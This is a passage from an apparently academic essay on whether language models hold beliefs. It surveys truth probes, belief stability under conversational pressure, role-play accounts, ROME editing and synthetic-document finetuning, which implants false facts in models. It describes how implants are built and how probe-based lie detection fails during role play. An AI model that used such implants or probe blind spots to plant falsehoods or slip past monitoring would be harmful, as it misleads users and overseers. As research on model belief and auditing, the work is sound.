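Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar phrasing, but their experiment can't always distinguish a missing belief from a failure to recognise the sentence. Someone who knows that Surat is in India may not realise that "Srta" is meant to be Surat, and a small model may read French badly. The Yoda sentences are better evidence for their conclusion, because a person who knew the facts would have little trouble with them. Ordinary paraphrases would be better still, but Haller and colleagues explain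 that they are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

### Changed answers and changed activations

A model can also change its answer while its internal state stays the same. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared the stability of answers and probe readings in 21 models. They found true statements that a model accepted, such as "The city of Surat is located in India". Then they put a hundred other statements in front of the question and asked again whether the original was true, false or neither. Some of the added statements were about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates, and others came from fiction, such as Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. The table gives the median share of accepted truths that the models no longer called true.

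| Added statements | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling modelled on real names and words | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, with spelling modelled on fictional ones | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| From fiction | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| From fiction, and true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

In the matching experiment with probes, the share was below 0.08 for every subject. The models in this experiment never read the hundred added statements. They processed each sentence alone, as before, and the researchers retrained the probe with the invented or fictional statements labelled as true. The low shares show that relabelling these statements hardly moves the boundary the probe draws. They don't support the conclusion that the models went on believing that Surat is in India while saying otherwise, because the experiment didn't test what happens in a model's activations after it reads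 a hundred statements about towns that don't exist.

The figures for answers also need careful interpretation, because Dies and colleagues counted "neither true nor false" as a retraction, and after a page of invented geography, a model might reasonably treat the next question as being about an invented world too.

### Truth directions during a conversation

Testing whether activations and answers change together requires examining both in the same conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes-or-no questions, gave the model each question with both possible answers filled in, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the word "yes" or "no" to pick out the factual answer. For each question, they subtracted the wrong answer's probe score from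 the right answer's, then added up the differences. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question contributes 5. A negative total means that the probe's direction has flipped, so that overall it now scores false answers as more factual than true ones.

After a few exchanges in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave absurd answers, the probe's readings flipped, and it classified false answers to basic science questions as factual. The probe may have found only which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore retrained it with opposite-day conversations included, still labelling the answers by the real facts, to get a direction unaffected by the game.

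They then replayed two long conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe's readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but its readings for questions about each conversation's topic flipped. Gemma's accuracy changed in much the same way.

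| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

So when the model gave false answers, its activations stopped marking the true ones, at least along this direction. An auditor using the probe as a lie detector would have seen nothing wrong when Gemma endorsed chakras.

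The direction might track what the current speaker would accept as true, which in most conversations coincides with the facts, so Gemma may not have come to believe in chakras. Lampinen and colleagues tested something close to this with a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each part in turn. It seems unlikely that Gemma's beliefs changed that often. When the text was instead a story about a civilisation inside the sun, apparently written by Gemma, the readings barely moved, although the story was full of falsehoods.

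Lampinen and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to role play rather than to a change in what the model knows or believes. Training the probe on opposite day had ruled out one alternative to the view that it tracks truth, but it hadn't ruled out role play. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and because they read the activations after supplying an answer, they couldn't check whether those activations cause the model's answers. In separate experiments, they altered activations before the model answered and found that the same alteration could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The changes they attribute to role play were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and slight in a 4-billion-parameter version, so larger models may be more prone to them.

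### Beliefs that should be hardest to dislodge

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) calls a belief core if many other beliefs, inferences and trusted sources depend on it. Your belief that the Earth is round is core, and you won't give it up even if you can't immediately answer an argument that the Earth is flat. But you will probably stop believing that your friend is in Germany if someone tells you they have left. A core belief need not be the one you are surest of. You may be certain of what you had for breakfast, but if you turned out to be wrong, you would have little else to revise.

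They chose five propositions that they thought should be core: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Moon landings were real, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. (They admit that Madrid is the weakest candidate.) In each conversation, the experimenter asserted something incompatible, such as that Barcelona is the capital, and the model rejected it. The experimenter then applied up to twenty turns of pressure without offering any evidence about the proposition itself. The pressure took four forms:

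- appeals to friendship or trust, such as asking the model to take a risk and rely on the user's judgement
- sceptical arguments that the model only repeats its training data and has no way to check it
- attempts to use the model's earlier concessions against it
- criticism of how the model was arguing, in place of a reply to what it said

Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement. They didn't count replies that admitted uncertainty but still affirmed the truth, or replies that the model presented as hypothetical.

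Appeals to friendship were enough to make all eight models in the first group, which included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, withdraw the claim under discussion, typically within three to eight turns. The second group consisted of eight successors available in February 2026. Some, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted the appeals and pointed out the contradictions the experimenter was trying to exploit. But Sokol and colleagues eventually got every model to withdraw its claim. The later models typically conceded that their confidence was only a product of training, then accepted that this applied to the claim, and finally withdrew it.

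This test is demanding, and its results are easy to overstate. Sokol and colleagues held five conversations for each model and proposition, and counted a model as failing to protect a proposition if it gave way in any of them. They don't report how often models failed, so we can't distinguish a model that gave way once from one that always did. They also count suspending judgement as a failure, along with saying that the Earth is flat, though a philosophy student who suspends judgement about everything after reading Descartes may still act on her ordinary beliefs. They tested no peripheral beliefs for comparison, so we can't tell whether the models protected the five propositions more than other beliefs, but not enough to pass. They conclude only that the models didn't protect these propositions under all the conditions tested. They studied only what the models wrote, so we don't know whether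 the models' activations changed, as Gemma's did, or still marked the Earth as round.

### Who the believer is

A model that asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another has contradicted itself only if the same believer made both statements. Suppose two shops use the same model to route deliveries. One manager tells it that a bridge is closed, and the other, who has older news, tells it that the bridge is open. The model sends the first shop's drivers round by the ring road and the second shop's drivers over the bridge. Both conversations use the same weights, and neither changes them. If the believer is the trained network, it seems to believe a contradiction or to have no view about the bridge. If each conversation has its own believer, the two believers disagree, as two people might, and neither contradicts itself.

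David Chalmers defends something like the second answer in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) discusses the candidates Chalmers considers, including the model itself and the hardware that runs it. The hardware is a poor candidate because a company may send successive messages in one conversation to different machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares the virtual entity to an online shopping cart, which remains one cart with the same contents even if computers around the world take turns running it.

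Chalmers says that these entities have quasi-beliefs. Roughly, something quasi-believes that the bridge is closed if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. Dennett uses the same standard but claims that meeting it is enough for belief. Congdon objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, the study of experience. The omission is serious if belief requires consciousness, but it matters less to an auditor who wants to predict routes.

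Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds give a different account in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), distinguishing the simulator (the network, the procedure for choosing tokens and an interface) from the characters it produces, called simulacra. They think it is inappropriate to ascribe beliefs to the dialogue agent, though a character can appear to have beliefs to the extent that the agent plays it convincingly. Shanahan adds elsewhere that the agent may be playing a range of characters at once. For instance, if a chatbot says it has thought of an animal, the conversation so far may fit a character thinking of an otter and one thinking of a hedgehog equally well, and the chatbot may name a different animal if the next few turns are rerun.

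Gemma's argument with itself fits the role-play account better than Chalmers's. The conversation had one memory but two opposed positions, and the readings followed whichever character was speaking. Shanahan also co-wrote the Gemma study, so its support for role play isn't independent. A defender of Chalmers could reply that the thing tied to the conversation was performing both parts and quasi-believed neither position, as a playwright needn't agree with any of her characters. A commenter on pauldfr's blog objects that talk of role play often comes from trying to find a single set of beliefs for a whole model, when each conversation has its own agent.

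On the role-play account, a character's beliefs are fictional, but they can still lead to harm. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, similarly treats conversations with chatbots as a kind of make-believe, although people can learn facts from fiction. Shanahan and his co-authors point out that the difference between playing an agent and being one begins to look moot once the system can send e-mails. If a character believes that it is being tested and behaves cautiously for that reason, the caution is real whoever the believer is. The role-play account does limit how far the auditor can generalise, because another user may bring out another character.

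### No belief, or a partial one

This could mean that the models have no beliefs and only produce whatever suits the latest text, or that their beliefs are partial or tied to a context, like Schwitzgebel's in-between cases. The difference is partly testable. If a model has context-bound beliefs, there should be a pattern in which ones persist and when, beyond how strongly the model supports each one.

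Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked for such a pattern. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which would make its belief about Oslo more fragile. To measure this, they took each statement *P* that a probe classified as believed and paired it with every other statement *x* that the model didn't disbelieve. They used a probe to estimate how strongly the model supported *P* given *x*, by giving it sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". The stability of *P* is

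γ(*P*) = (number of *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) stays above the threshold for belief) / (number of *x*).

If there are 200 such statements and the support for *P* stays above the threshold for 150 of them, γ(*P*) is 0.75.

Across twelve models, average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The researchers also challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones changed more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The statements with less stable beliefs tended to be the same from model to model, though the correlations were modest, and the shared statements and probing method might explain some of the agreement.

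These regularities count against the view that the models have only momentary reactions. So does the fact that Gemma's answers about general science held up through a conversation in which it claimed to be a god. But a character who claims to be a god could still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum, so the Gemma result may show only that many characters draw on the same information in the weights.

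People waver too. They answer differently when a pollster rewords a question, agree with friends to avoid an argument, and interpret new evidence in light of what they already believe. We don't conclude that they have no beliefs, so instability alone can't show that a model has none. We also can't assume that people would do much better than the models against twenty turns of Sokol and colleagues' pressure, because nobody has tried it on people.

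Wavering is still different from acting. An actor who plays a flat-Earther every night still expects his flight to follow a route across a globe. His belief shows when something outside the play depends on it. After GPT-4o gave in and said that the Earth is flat, it described ships that recede without dipping below the horizon. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that this might be a consequence of a new belief or just more of the performance. A better test would be to ask the model, in the same conversation, to write a program that calculates flight distances. If the program treated the Earth as a sphere, the model would be more like the actor. If it used a flat map, the change would have affected something closer to action.

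Even then, the next conversation would start with the same weights, and the model would most likely treat the Earth as round again. A person who is argued out of a belief may still lack it the next day. By this measure, a model's standing dispositions are more stable than a person's, but what it accepts within a conversation can be much less stable. It is therefore reasonable to ascribe context-bound beliefs to a model on matters such as basic science, at least on theories that require only the right dispositions. When the model has been given a role in a conversation, a truth reading on that topic is evidence only about the role.

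An auditor who measures whether a model believes it is being tested can require that the measurement stay the same when she adds a typo, translates the task or gives the model a different name, and that it change when she removes the evidence of a test. The belief may differ between conversations, because some are tests and others aren't.

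## Adding or removing one belief at a time

According to folk psychology, Henry can forget where the car keys are and nothing else, though Frances Egan cautioned that, strictly speaking, no belief changes alone. If Henry no longer believes that the keys are in the refrigerator, he has presumably also stopped believing that something in the refrigerator would start the car. So a fair test of whether a network can gain or lose one belief should check whether the beliefs that depend on it also change and the rest stay the same.

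Researchers have run versions of this test since the early 2020s under the name "model editing." Most wanted to correct outdated or dangerous information in a language model without retraining it from scratch.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), an influential early method, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Later methods have largely replaced it, but its formula is still the best illustration of how an edit affects everything the editor wanted to leave unchanged.

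Each layer of a transformer contains a block of ordinary units, and the last step in that block multiplies a vector *k* by a matrix of weights *W*. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that ROME is based on the idea that any such multiplication can serve as a memory, with *k* as the key and *Wk* as the value stored under it. When a model reads "The Space Needle is in", the vector at the last token of "Space Needle" acts as the key, and the value helps make "Seattle" the likely next word.

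Suppose an editor wants the model to say "London" instead. She records the key *k*. Then she searches, by the same kind of small adjustments that training uses, for a value *v*\* that would make the model answer "London" if it replaced *Wk*. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), this step also samples other inputs for which the model's output should not change. Finally she alters the matrix so that the old key produces the new value:

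*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

The difference *v*\* − *Wk* is the change she intends. The rest of the formula determines what share of that change each key *j* receives. The share is *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*j* / *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*, which is 1 when *j* is *k*. The matrix *C* records which keys are common in a large sample of ordinary text.

Suppose each key has only two numbers and *C* is the identity matrix, which has no effect. Let the Space Needle's key be (1, 0), and let the key for something unrelated, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, be (0.6, 0.8). The bridge's share is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so its output moves by 0.6 of the change intended for the Space Needle, even though the edit was meant to leave the bridge's output unchanged.

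A realistic *C* reduces this damage. Suppose nearly all the keys in the sample text point in the same direction as the bridge's, so that *C* has the rows (0.46, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.74). The bridge's share then falls to about 0.08, but the share of the key (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the bridge's, rises from 0.8 to about 1.19. The formula minimises the average disturbance over ordinary text, partly by shifting it onto keys that seldom occur there.

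Two facts can share every weight and still be edited separately if their keys don't overlap, as in the toy network about copper and gold. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.01. But keys aren't random, and similar subjects probably have similar keys, so researchers who have changed a model's answers about Paris also check its answers about Marseille.

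Even a clean edit may not change a belief. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports that ROME's edits are directional, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" need separate edits. A person who accepted one sentence and rejected the other would have misunderstood something. ROME seems to change something more like a link from a name to the words that follow it than a belief about a building.

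### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They scrambled the model's input for the subject's name, restored the original activations at a few layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability this recovered. For instance, a model might give "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 when the name is scrambled. If restoring layers 4 to 8 recovers most of the difference, those layers seem to carry the fact and are a natural place to edit.

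Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that this reasoning fails. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly, and edited each fact at nine layers. Edits with ROME at layer 6 achieved on average 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability, and edits at every other layer they tried except the last achieved more than 96%. Yet for many facts, causal tracing pointed to layers well outside the range normally edited. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful where tracing found more of the fact (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

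These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works, because when nearly every edit succeeds, little variation is left for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained much less in those tests, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The facts were all short English completions and the models were small, so larger models might behave differently.

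They suggest this happens because an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Every layer adds its results to the residual stream, so a large enough addition at any layer may decide the answer. Editing a layer so that the model outputs "London" therefore doesn't show that the model's belief about Seattle was stored in that layer.

So the question of where a model keeps a fact is ambiguous. An auditor may want to know where she can read the fact, which activations matter when the model uses it, or which weights she could change to alter it. An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

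The result also casts doubt on whether editing removes anything. To erase a fact, Hase and colleagues lowered the probability of "Spain" after "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The model's probabilities must still add up to 1, so some other continuation becomes more likely. Henry, by contrast, ends up with no opinion about where his keys are. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, a conceptual ICLR essay without experiments, argues that forgetting in a network is closer to suppression than deletion, because many layers encode the same fact and one update rarely reaches all of them. This fits the evidence that edits override facts without removing them.

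### Editing as belief revision

If editing one belief should also change others, researchers need a way to decide which ones. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is the old philosophical problem of belief revision, which has no agreed solution.

Their simplest example is a model that learns that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter* rather than *Renaissance*. It should now say that she has released eight studio albums and still say that she was born in Texas. It is unclear how many songs it should think she has written. Other edits have even less certain consequences. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American or both Canadian. If the Moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts may have brought back cheese and reported it as rock, or something stranger may have happened.

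The implications of a new fact also depend on what else the believer accepts, so a model's odd conclusion after an edit could be a mistake or a reasonable inference from odd background beliefs. A person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so, but an editor usually gives the model a sentence with no source. If a model plays many characters, as the role-play account holds, it is unclear whose belief the editor is changing.

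Hase and colleagues built an invented world from real names so that their test would have right answers. They generated 204 million tokens of simple statements about people, places and teams, in which some properties made others likely. For example, where someone studied affected her probable occupation. They trained a small transformer on this text and computed what an ideal reasoner following the rules of probability would conclude from the same text plus one new fact. Then they edited the transformer by finetuning (further training), keeping the change to its weights as narrow as ROME's.

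One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University. Given this fact, the ideal reasoner concluded that she was probably a politician, rather than a Hollywood producer as it had predicted before. The edited model gave the new university but didn't change its answer about her job. This was typical of the edits. The model gave the edited fact correctly in essentially every case, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But where the edit should have changed a second answer about the same person, the model's accuracy on that answer fell from 97% to 1%.

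The standard is severe because occupations in the invented world depend on education alone, so the ideal reasoner discards everything it has read about Coates's old job. A person who had read many times that she was a producer would not ordinarily give that up on learning that she had studied elsewhere. The transformer was also very small, and it had not learned what "not" and "or" meant even before the edits. Still, anyone who had read the 1990 argument would expect a change in shared weights to disturb too much, and these edits disturbed too little. A state that a model can gain without drawing any conclusions from it hardly counts as a belief.

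### Synthetic-document finetuning

Synthetic-document finetuning (SDF) is a quite different way to change what a model accepts. Researchers have one language model write thousands of documents that presuppose a false claim, then train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared SDF with ROME's successors and with stating the claim in the model's prompt, to measure what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training.

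The researchers began each implant with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim was true. They used it to generate 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages and put a fixed tag before each synthetic document, so that the model would learn the fact without learning to bring it up all the time. For the prompting method, they had a model write 20 persuasive prompts and used the best one. For direct editing, they broke the description into short single-fact statements and then used AlphaEdit.

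They tried 24 false facts on Llama 3.3 70B, and measured depth in three ways.

- **Generality.** The model had to use the claim in tasks that never mentioned it. If it had learned that cakes bake at 450°F and not 350°F, would it write code for a smart oven accordingly, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget from ovens that run hotter and wear out sooner?
- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.
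- **Internal representation.** They checked whether truth probes classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false.

AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it was designed for single associations, but giving it many more rephrasings of each statement did not consistently improve its results.

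Prompting and SDF both passed the tests of generality, except on the most absurd claims. When challenged, prompted models often dropped the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it and defended it with details from their training documents. The researchers also told an untrained model to pretend that the claim was true. It answered ordinary questions as they wanted but did poorly when asked to examine its own reasoning, which suggests that SDF models are probably not just pretending.

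Longer reasoning didn't make much difference either. A Qwen model trained on the cake claim acknowledged in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice, but still settled on 450°F. Mentioning the old temperature doesn't necessarily mean the model still partly believed it, since people who change their minds usually remember what they used to think.

Some of these scores may overstate how well the method works. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers, which are what we would expect from an unsure model. The argument also lasted only four turns, whereas Sokol and colleagues used twenty against facts the models had learned in the ordinary way.

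The ordinary truth probes did not distinguish prompting from SDF. Both methods made the false claim register as true and the true one as false, even though the prompted models easily gave up the false claim. This matches what happened when Gemma took on a role in conversation, and is another reason not to treat a truth reading alone as evidence of belief.

Slocum and colleagues therefore built a harder test. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, and also included 20 true claims the model had already learned. They trained each probe to separate false from true on 59 of the 60 claims, then tested it on the remaining one.

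| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the probes detect SDF's false facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | none |
| Event before the data ends | Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | two of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | all |
| Blatant error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | all |

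The results in the top row are less impressive than they look because the model had seen nothing to contradict those claims and often found them plausible before it was trained on them. The lower rows are also weaker evidence of failure than they seem, since one of the probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the model may have stored the implanted facts as surprising without disbelieving them.

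### The facts that did not take

The gravity claim is the clearest failure. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. On Schwitzgebel's account, this would be an in-between case of believing.

Failures like this were fairly predictable. Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most of their measures, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well a claim was implanted. So whether a model accepts a new belief depends on what it already accepts. W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian described people's beliefs as a web in which those near the centre are harder to overturn than those at the edge. The implants behave as if the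 model had such a web. That makes them more like beliefs, but it also means that an editor can't add any belief she likes and keep all the others.

A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the claim roughly as well as one trained on 40,000 varied documents, but only the second model used the claim in estimates and indirect reasoning. Practice in many contexts made the claim function as a belief, and it is hard to see how altering a single association could supply that practice.

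Unlike a careful person, the models gave no extra weight to claims from good sources. Replacing the fictional experts and institutions in the documents with well-known ones, or removing them altogether, made no difference to how firmly the models adopted the claim. They seem to have responded mainly to how clearly and consistently the documents repeated it.

### What else changes

Training a model on one subject also makes it bring up that subject too often. One of the false claims in *Believe It or Not* concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the neurological disease ALS. If someone asked about careers in healthcare policy, a model trained on this claim without precautions might recommend reading about Relyvrio. The tag and the ordinary web pages greatly reduced this effect, though the models still mentioned their implanted subjects somewhat more often than before training.

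Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found mixed evidence about such side effects. They used SDF to train 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on a different false fact. They then used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they would tend to produce, and counted how often words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were frequent when the original model processed a false claim. In a trained copy, they were rare for the claim it had learned but still frequent for other false claims. The training had changed the model's attitude to one falsehood without making it credulous in general.

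But the SDF copies had become worse at telling real things from fictional ones, which nobody had tried to change. Sutradhar and Roger asked whether various things were real or fictional, and compared the answers for fictional things, such as Hogwarts and an invented river called the Ondari, with those for real things. The copies had largely lost the original model's ability to separate the two groups well. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics did not noticeably fall, so a routine check would have missed the damage. Precautions like those in *Believe It or Not* might limit it.

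Sutradhar and Roger also developed a method that makes it much easier to add and remove a belief. They trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a marked slot stating the fact. Afterwards they could write a new claim in the slot, and the model would often treat it as something it knew. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the claim without citing the prompt was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The trained model also kept most of its ability to distinguish real things from invented ones. Its beliefs held up less well when challenged than those from ordinary SDF. For claims about the model's own situation, such as whether someone is testing it, Sutradhar and Roger do not claim to have produced belief. They say they use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believed the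 claim.

A claim in the prompt's slot can be added or removed on its own, but this discreteness is a feature of the prompt, much as it is a feature of a language agent's written memory. The weights make the model generally disposed to accept whatever the slot contains.

### Is this the hidden code?

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code for individual beliefs would undermine their argument. Of the methods described here, ROME comes closest to such a code, because it has a general rule for turning a new association into a change of weights. But the editor finds the new value by searching for one that produces the answer she wants, without having to read the old one. The rule also works at layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, and the edits lack the consequences a belief should have. SDF produces something much more like a belief, but it does so without a code, much as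 a teacher can correct one of a pupil's mistakes without knowing anything about neurons.

The success of SDF would not have surprised Ramsey and colleagues either. Their Network B accepted one more proposition than Network A, yet they denied that any part of Network B encoded the extra proposition. An editor can undo SDF exactly by subtracting the change in the weights, but this shows only that she kept a copy of the change. The same method could have turned Network B back into Network A.

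The experiments do count against going further than the 1990 argument and concluding that, because a network's facts share weights, it can't gain one without upsetting the rest. For plausible claims that little else depends on, a large language model can come reasonably close to meeting the requirement in Henry's case, at least for adding a belief. But successful editing is poor evidence that each belief has its own identifiable state in the weights. It would be better evidence if a method could read an ordinary, unedited belief from a model's weights without first asking the model about it, and then remove that belief and whatever depended on it, leaving the model with no opinion. Neither ROME nor SDF does this.

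## Identifying which belief caused an output

Inspector Clouseau, the detective in the *Pink Panther* films, is questioning a butler, who says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief would let him infer that the butler is lying, and he might use only one of them or both.

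Folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about which of two beliefs Clouseau, the detective in the 1990 argument, used to reach his conclusion. Stich, following Andy Clark, called this assumption the principle of individual efficacy. Ramsey and colleagues also allowed that Clouseau might have reached his conclusion some time ago and now only be repeating it, in which case neither belief need be active now.

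Editing a model's weights doesn't answer this question. Clouseau has both beliefs, and we want to know which one he used.

### Shared weights and separate causes

If Clouseau's memory worked like Network A, the same weights and biases would store the facts about the hotel and the train, and all of those weights and biases would be used whichever fact he was considering. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that in such a network, questions about which belief played a role "seem to have no clear meaning". They thought these questions would have no answer, not just one that was hard to find.

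Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, traced this conclusion to the idea that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, so is every other representation they encode. They offered a network of their own as a counterexample.

The toy network about copper and gold shows how such a counterexample is possible. Its weights are the sum of four lessons, each of which added or subtracted a quarter of a sentence's pattern, so we can calculate how much each lesson contributes to any output. To find the copper lesson's contribution to the verdict on gold, we multiply the matching entries of the copper and gold patterns, add the results and take a quarter of the sum. The sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the copper lesson contributes nothing, and neither do the lessons about wood and silver. The gold lesson's sum is 4, so it contributes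 1, which is the whole output. Only the gold lesson affects this verdict, even though all four weights help produce it and each stores all four facts.

So shared weights don't by themselves make the question meaningless. But this network is unusually easy to analyse, because its output is a simple sum and its patterns are at right angles to each other. Network A has hidden units that don't respond in proportion to their input, so we can't divide its output among its lessons in this way.

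Even in the toy network, the weights alone don't show which lesson was responsible for a verdict. A second network could learn only "Mercury conducts electricity", with the pattern +1, +1, −1, +1, by adding half of that pattern to its weights. Its weights would then be 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, the same as the first network's, so it would also give the right verdicts on copper, wood, silver and gold. The two networks would differ only in their histories, with the verdict on gold coming from a lesson about gold in the first and from a lesson about mercury in the second.

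Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that the features of their network that were causally discrete were not truly distributed, while the distributed features were not really discrete. One could make a similar complaint about the toy network. The input patterns are what keep the lessons apart, and whoever designed the network chose those patterns. The complaint is less convincing if training itself produces separate directions in activation space. A direction can involve every unit in a layer, and a researcher may still be able to change the activations along it while leaving other directions alone. Whether Ramsey's dilemma applies to language models therefore depends on what training produces. (On whether "believes that *p*" is projectable, Ramsey was more inclined to agree with Forster and Saidel, and he revised what he had said in 1990.)

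### Clark's test and Stich's objection

Clark thought we could identify the active belief without finding a separate part for it. He proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted that way without the belief. Stich illustrates this with a man who sees a car crash and dials 999. The man wouldn't have dialled if he hadn't seen the crash, but he would have dialled even if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. So the call was caused by his belief about the crash, not the one about cats.

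The test is supposed to work even if the same weights store both beliefs. Clark reserved it for genuine believers, who he thought must grasp the relevant concepts and have a conscious mental life. An auditor who doubts that a language model is conscious can still use the test to find which of the model's states affect its behaviour.

Stich objected that Clark's test gives the wrong answer about Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau was thinking about the train and inferred from his belief about it that the butler was lying, without using his belief about the hotel. If he had lacked the belief about the train, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. The belief about the train would then fail Clark's test for being a cause, even though it was the one he used. Stich called such conclusions overdetermined and thought they were common. People often have several beliefs that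 would lead them to the same conclusion, and several reasons for doing the same thing.

Clark took a more radical position in his book *Associative Engines*. Stich quotes him there as rejecting the idea that folk psychology must treat beliefs and desires as "straightforwardly causally potent". If Clark is right, there may be no fact about which belief Clouseau used, and Clark no longer needs a test to find it. But people do care about such facts. For example, an employment tribunal may have to decide whether a company dismissed someone for being late or for joining a union, when the managers knew about both.

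Clark's test has another difficulty with networks, because many different changes to the weights would remove a given belief. Some of the changes that would stop Network A from accepting "Cats have fur" would also change its verdicts about dogs, so what the network would have done without the belief may depend on which change we imagine. This is less of a problem for occurrent beliefs, since a researcher can change the activations in a single run and leave the weights alone.

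### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. Causal tracing is a version that starts from a scrambled input. Researchers can also patch between two ordinary prompts, which makes it easier to say what they changed.

Suppose she wants to know where a language model represents that the morning train no longer runs. She could proceed as follows.

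1. She writes two versions of the butler's story with the same number of tokens. In version A the train has stopped running, and in version B it still runs. Neither version mentions the hotel.
2. She gives the model version A, saves its activations at every layer and token, and records the probability it assigns to the answer "lying".
3. She does the same with version B.
4. She runs version B again. At one layer and token, she overwrites the activations with those she saved from version A, and the later layers then compute their results from the altered state.
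5. She measures how far the answer has moved towards the answer for version A, and repeats the experiment at other places.

If *P*ₐ and *P*ᵦ are the probabilities of "lying" in the two ordinary runs and *P* is the probability in the patched run, the share of the difference that she has transferred is

(*P* − *P*ᵦ) / (*P*ₐ − *P*ᵦ).

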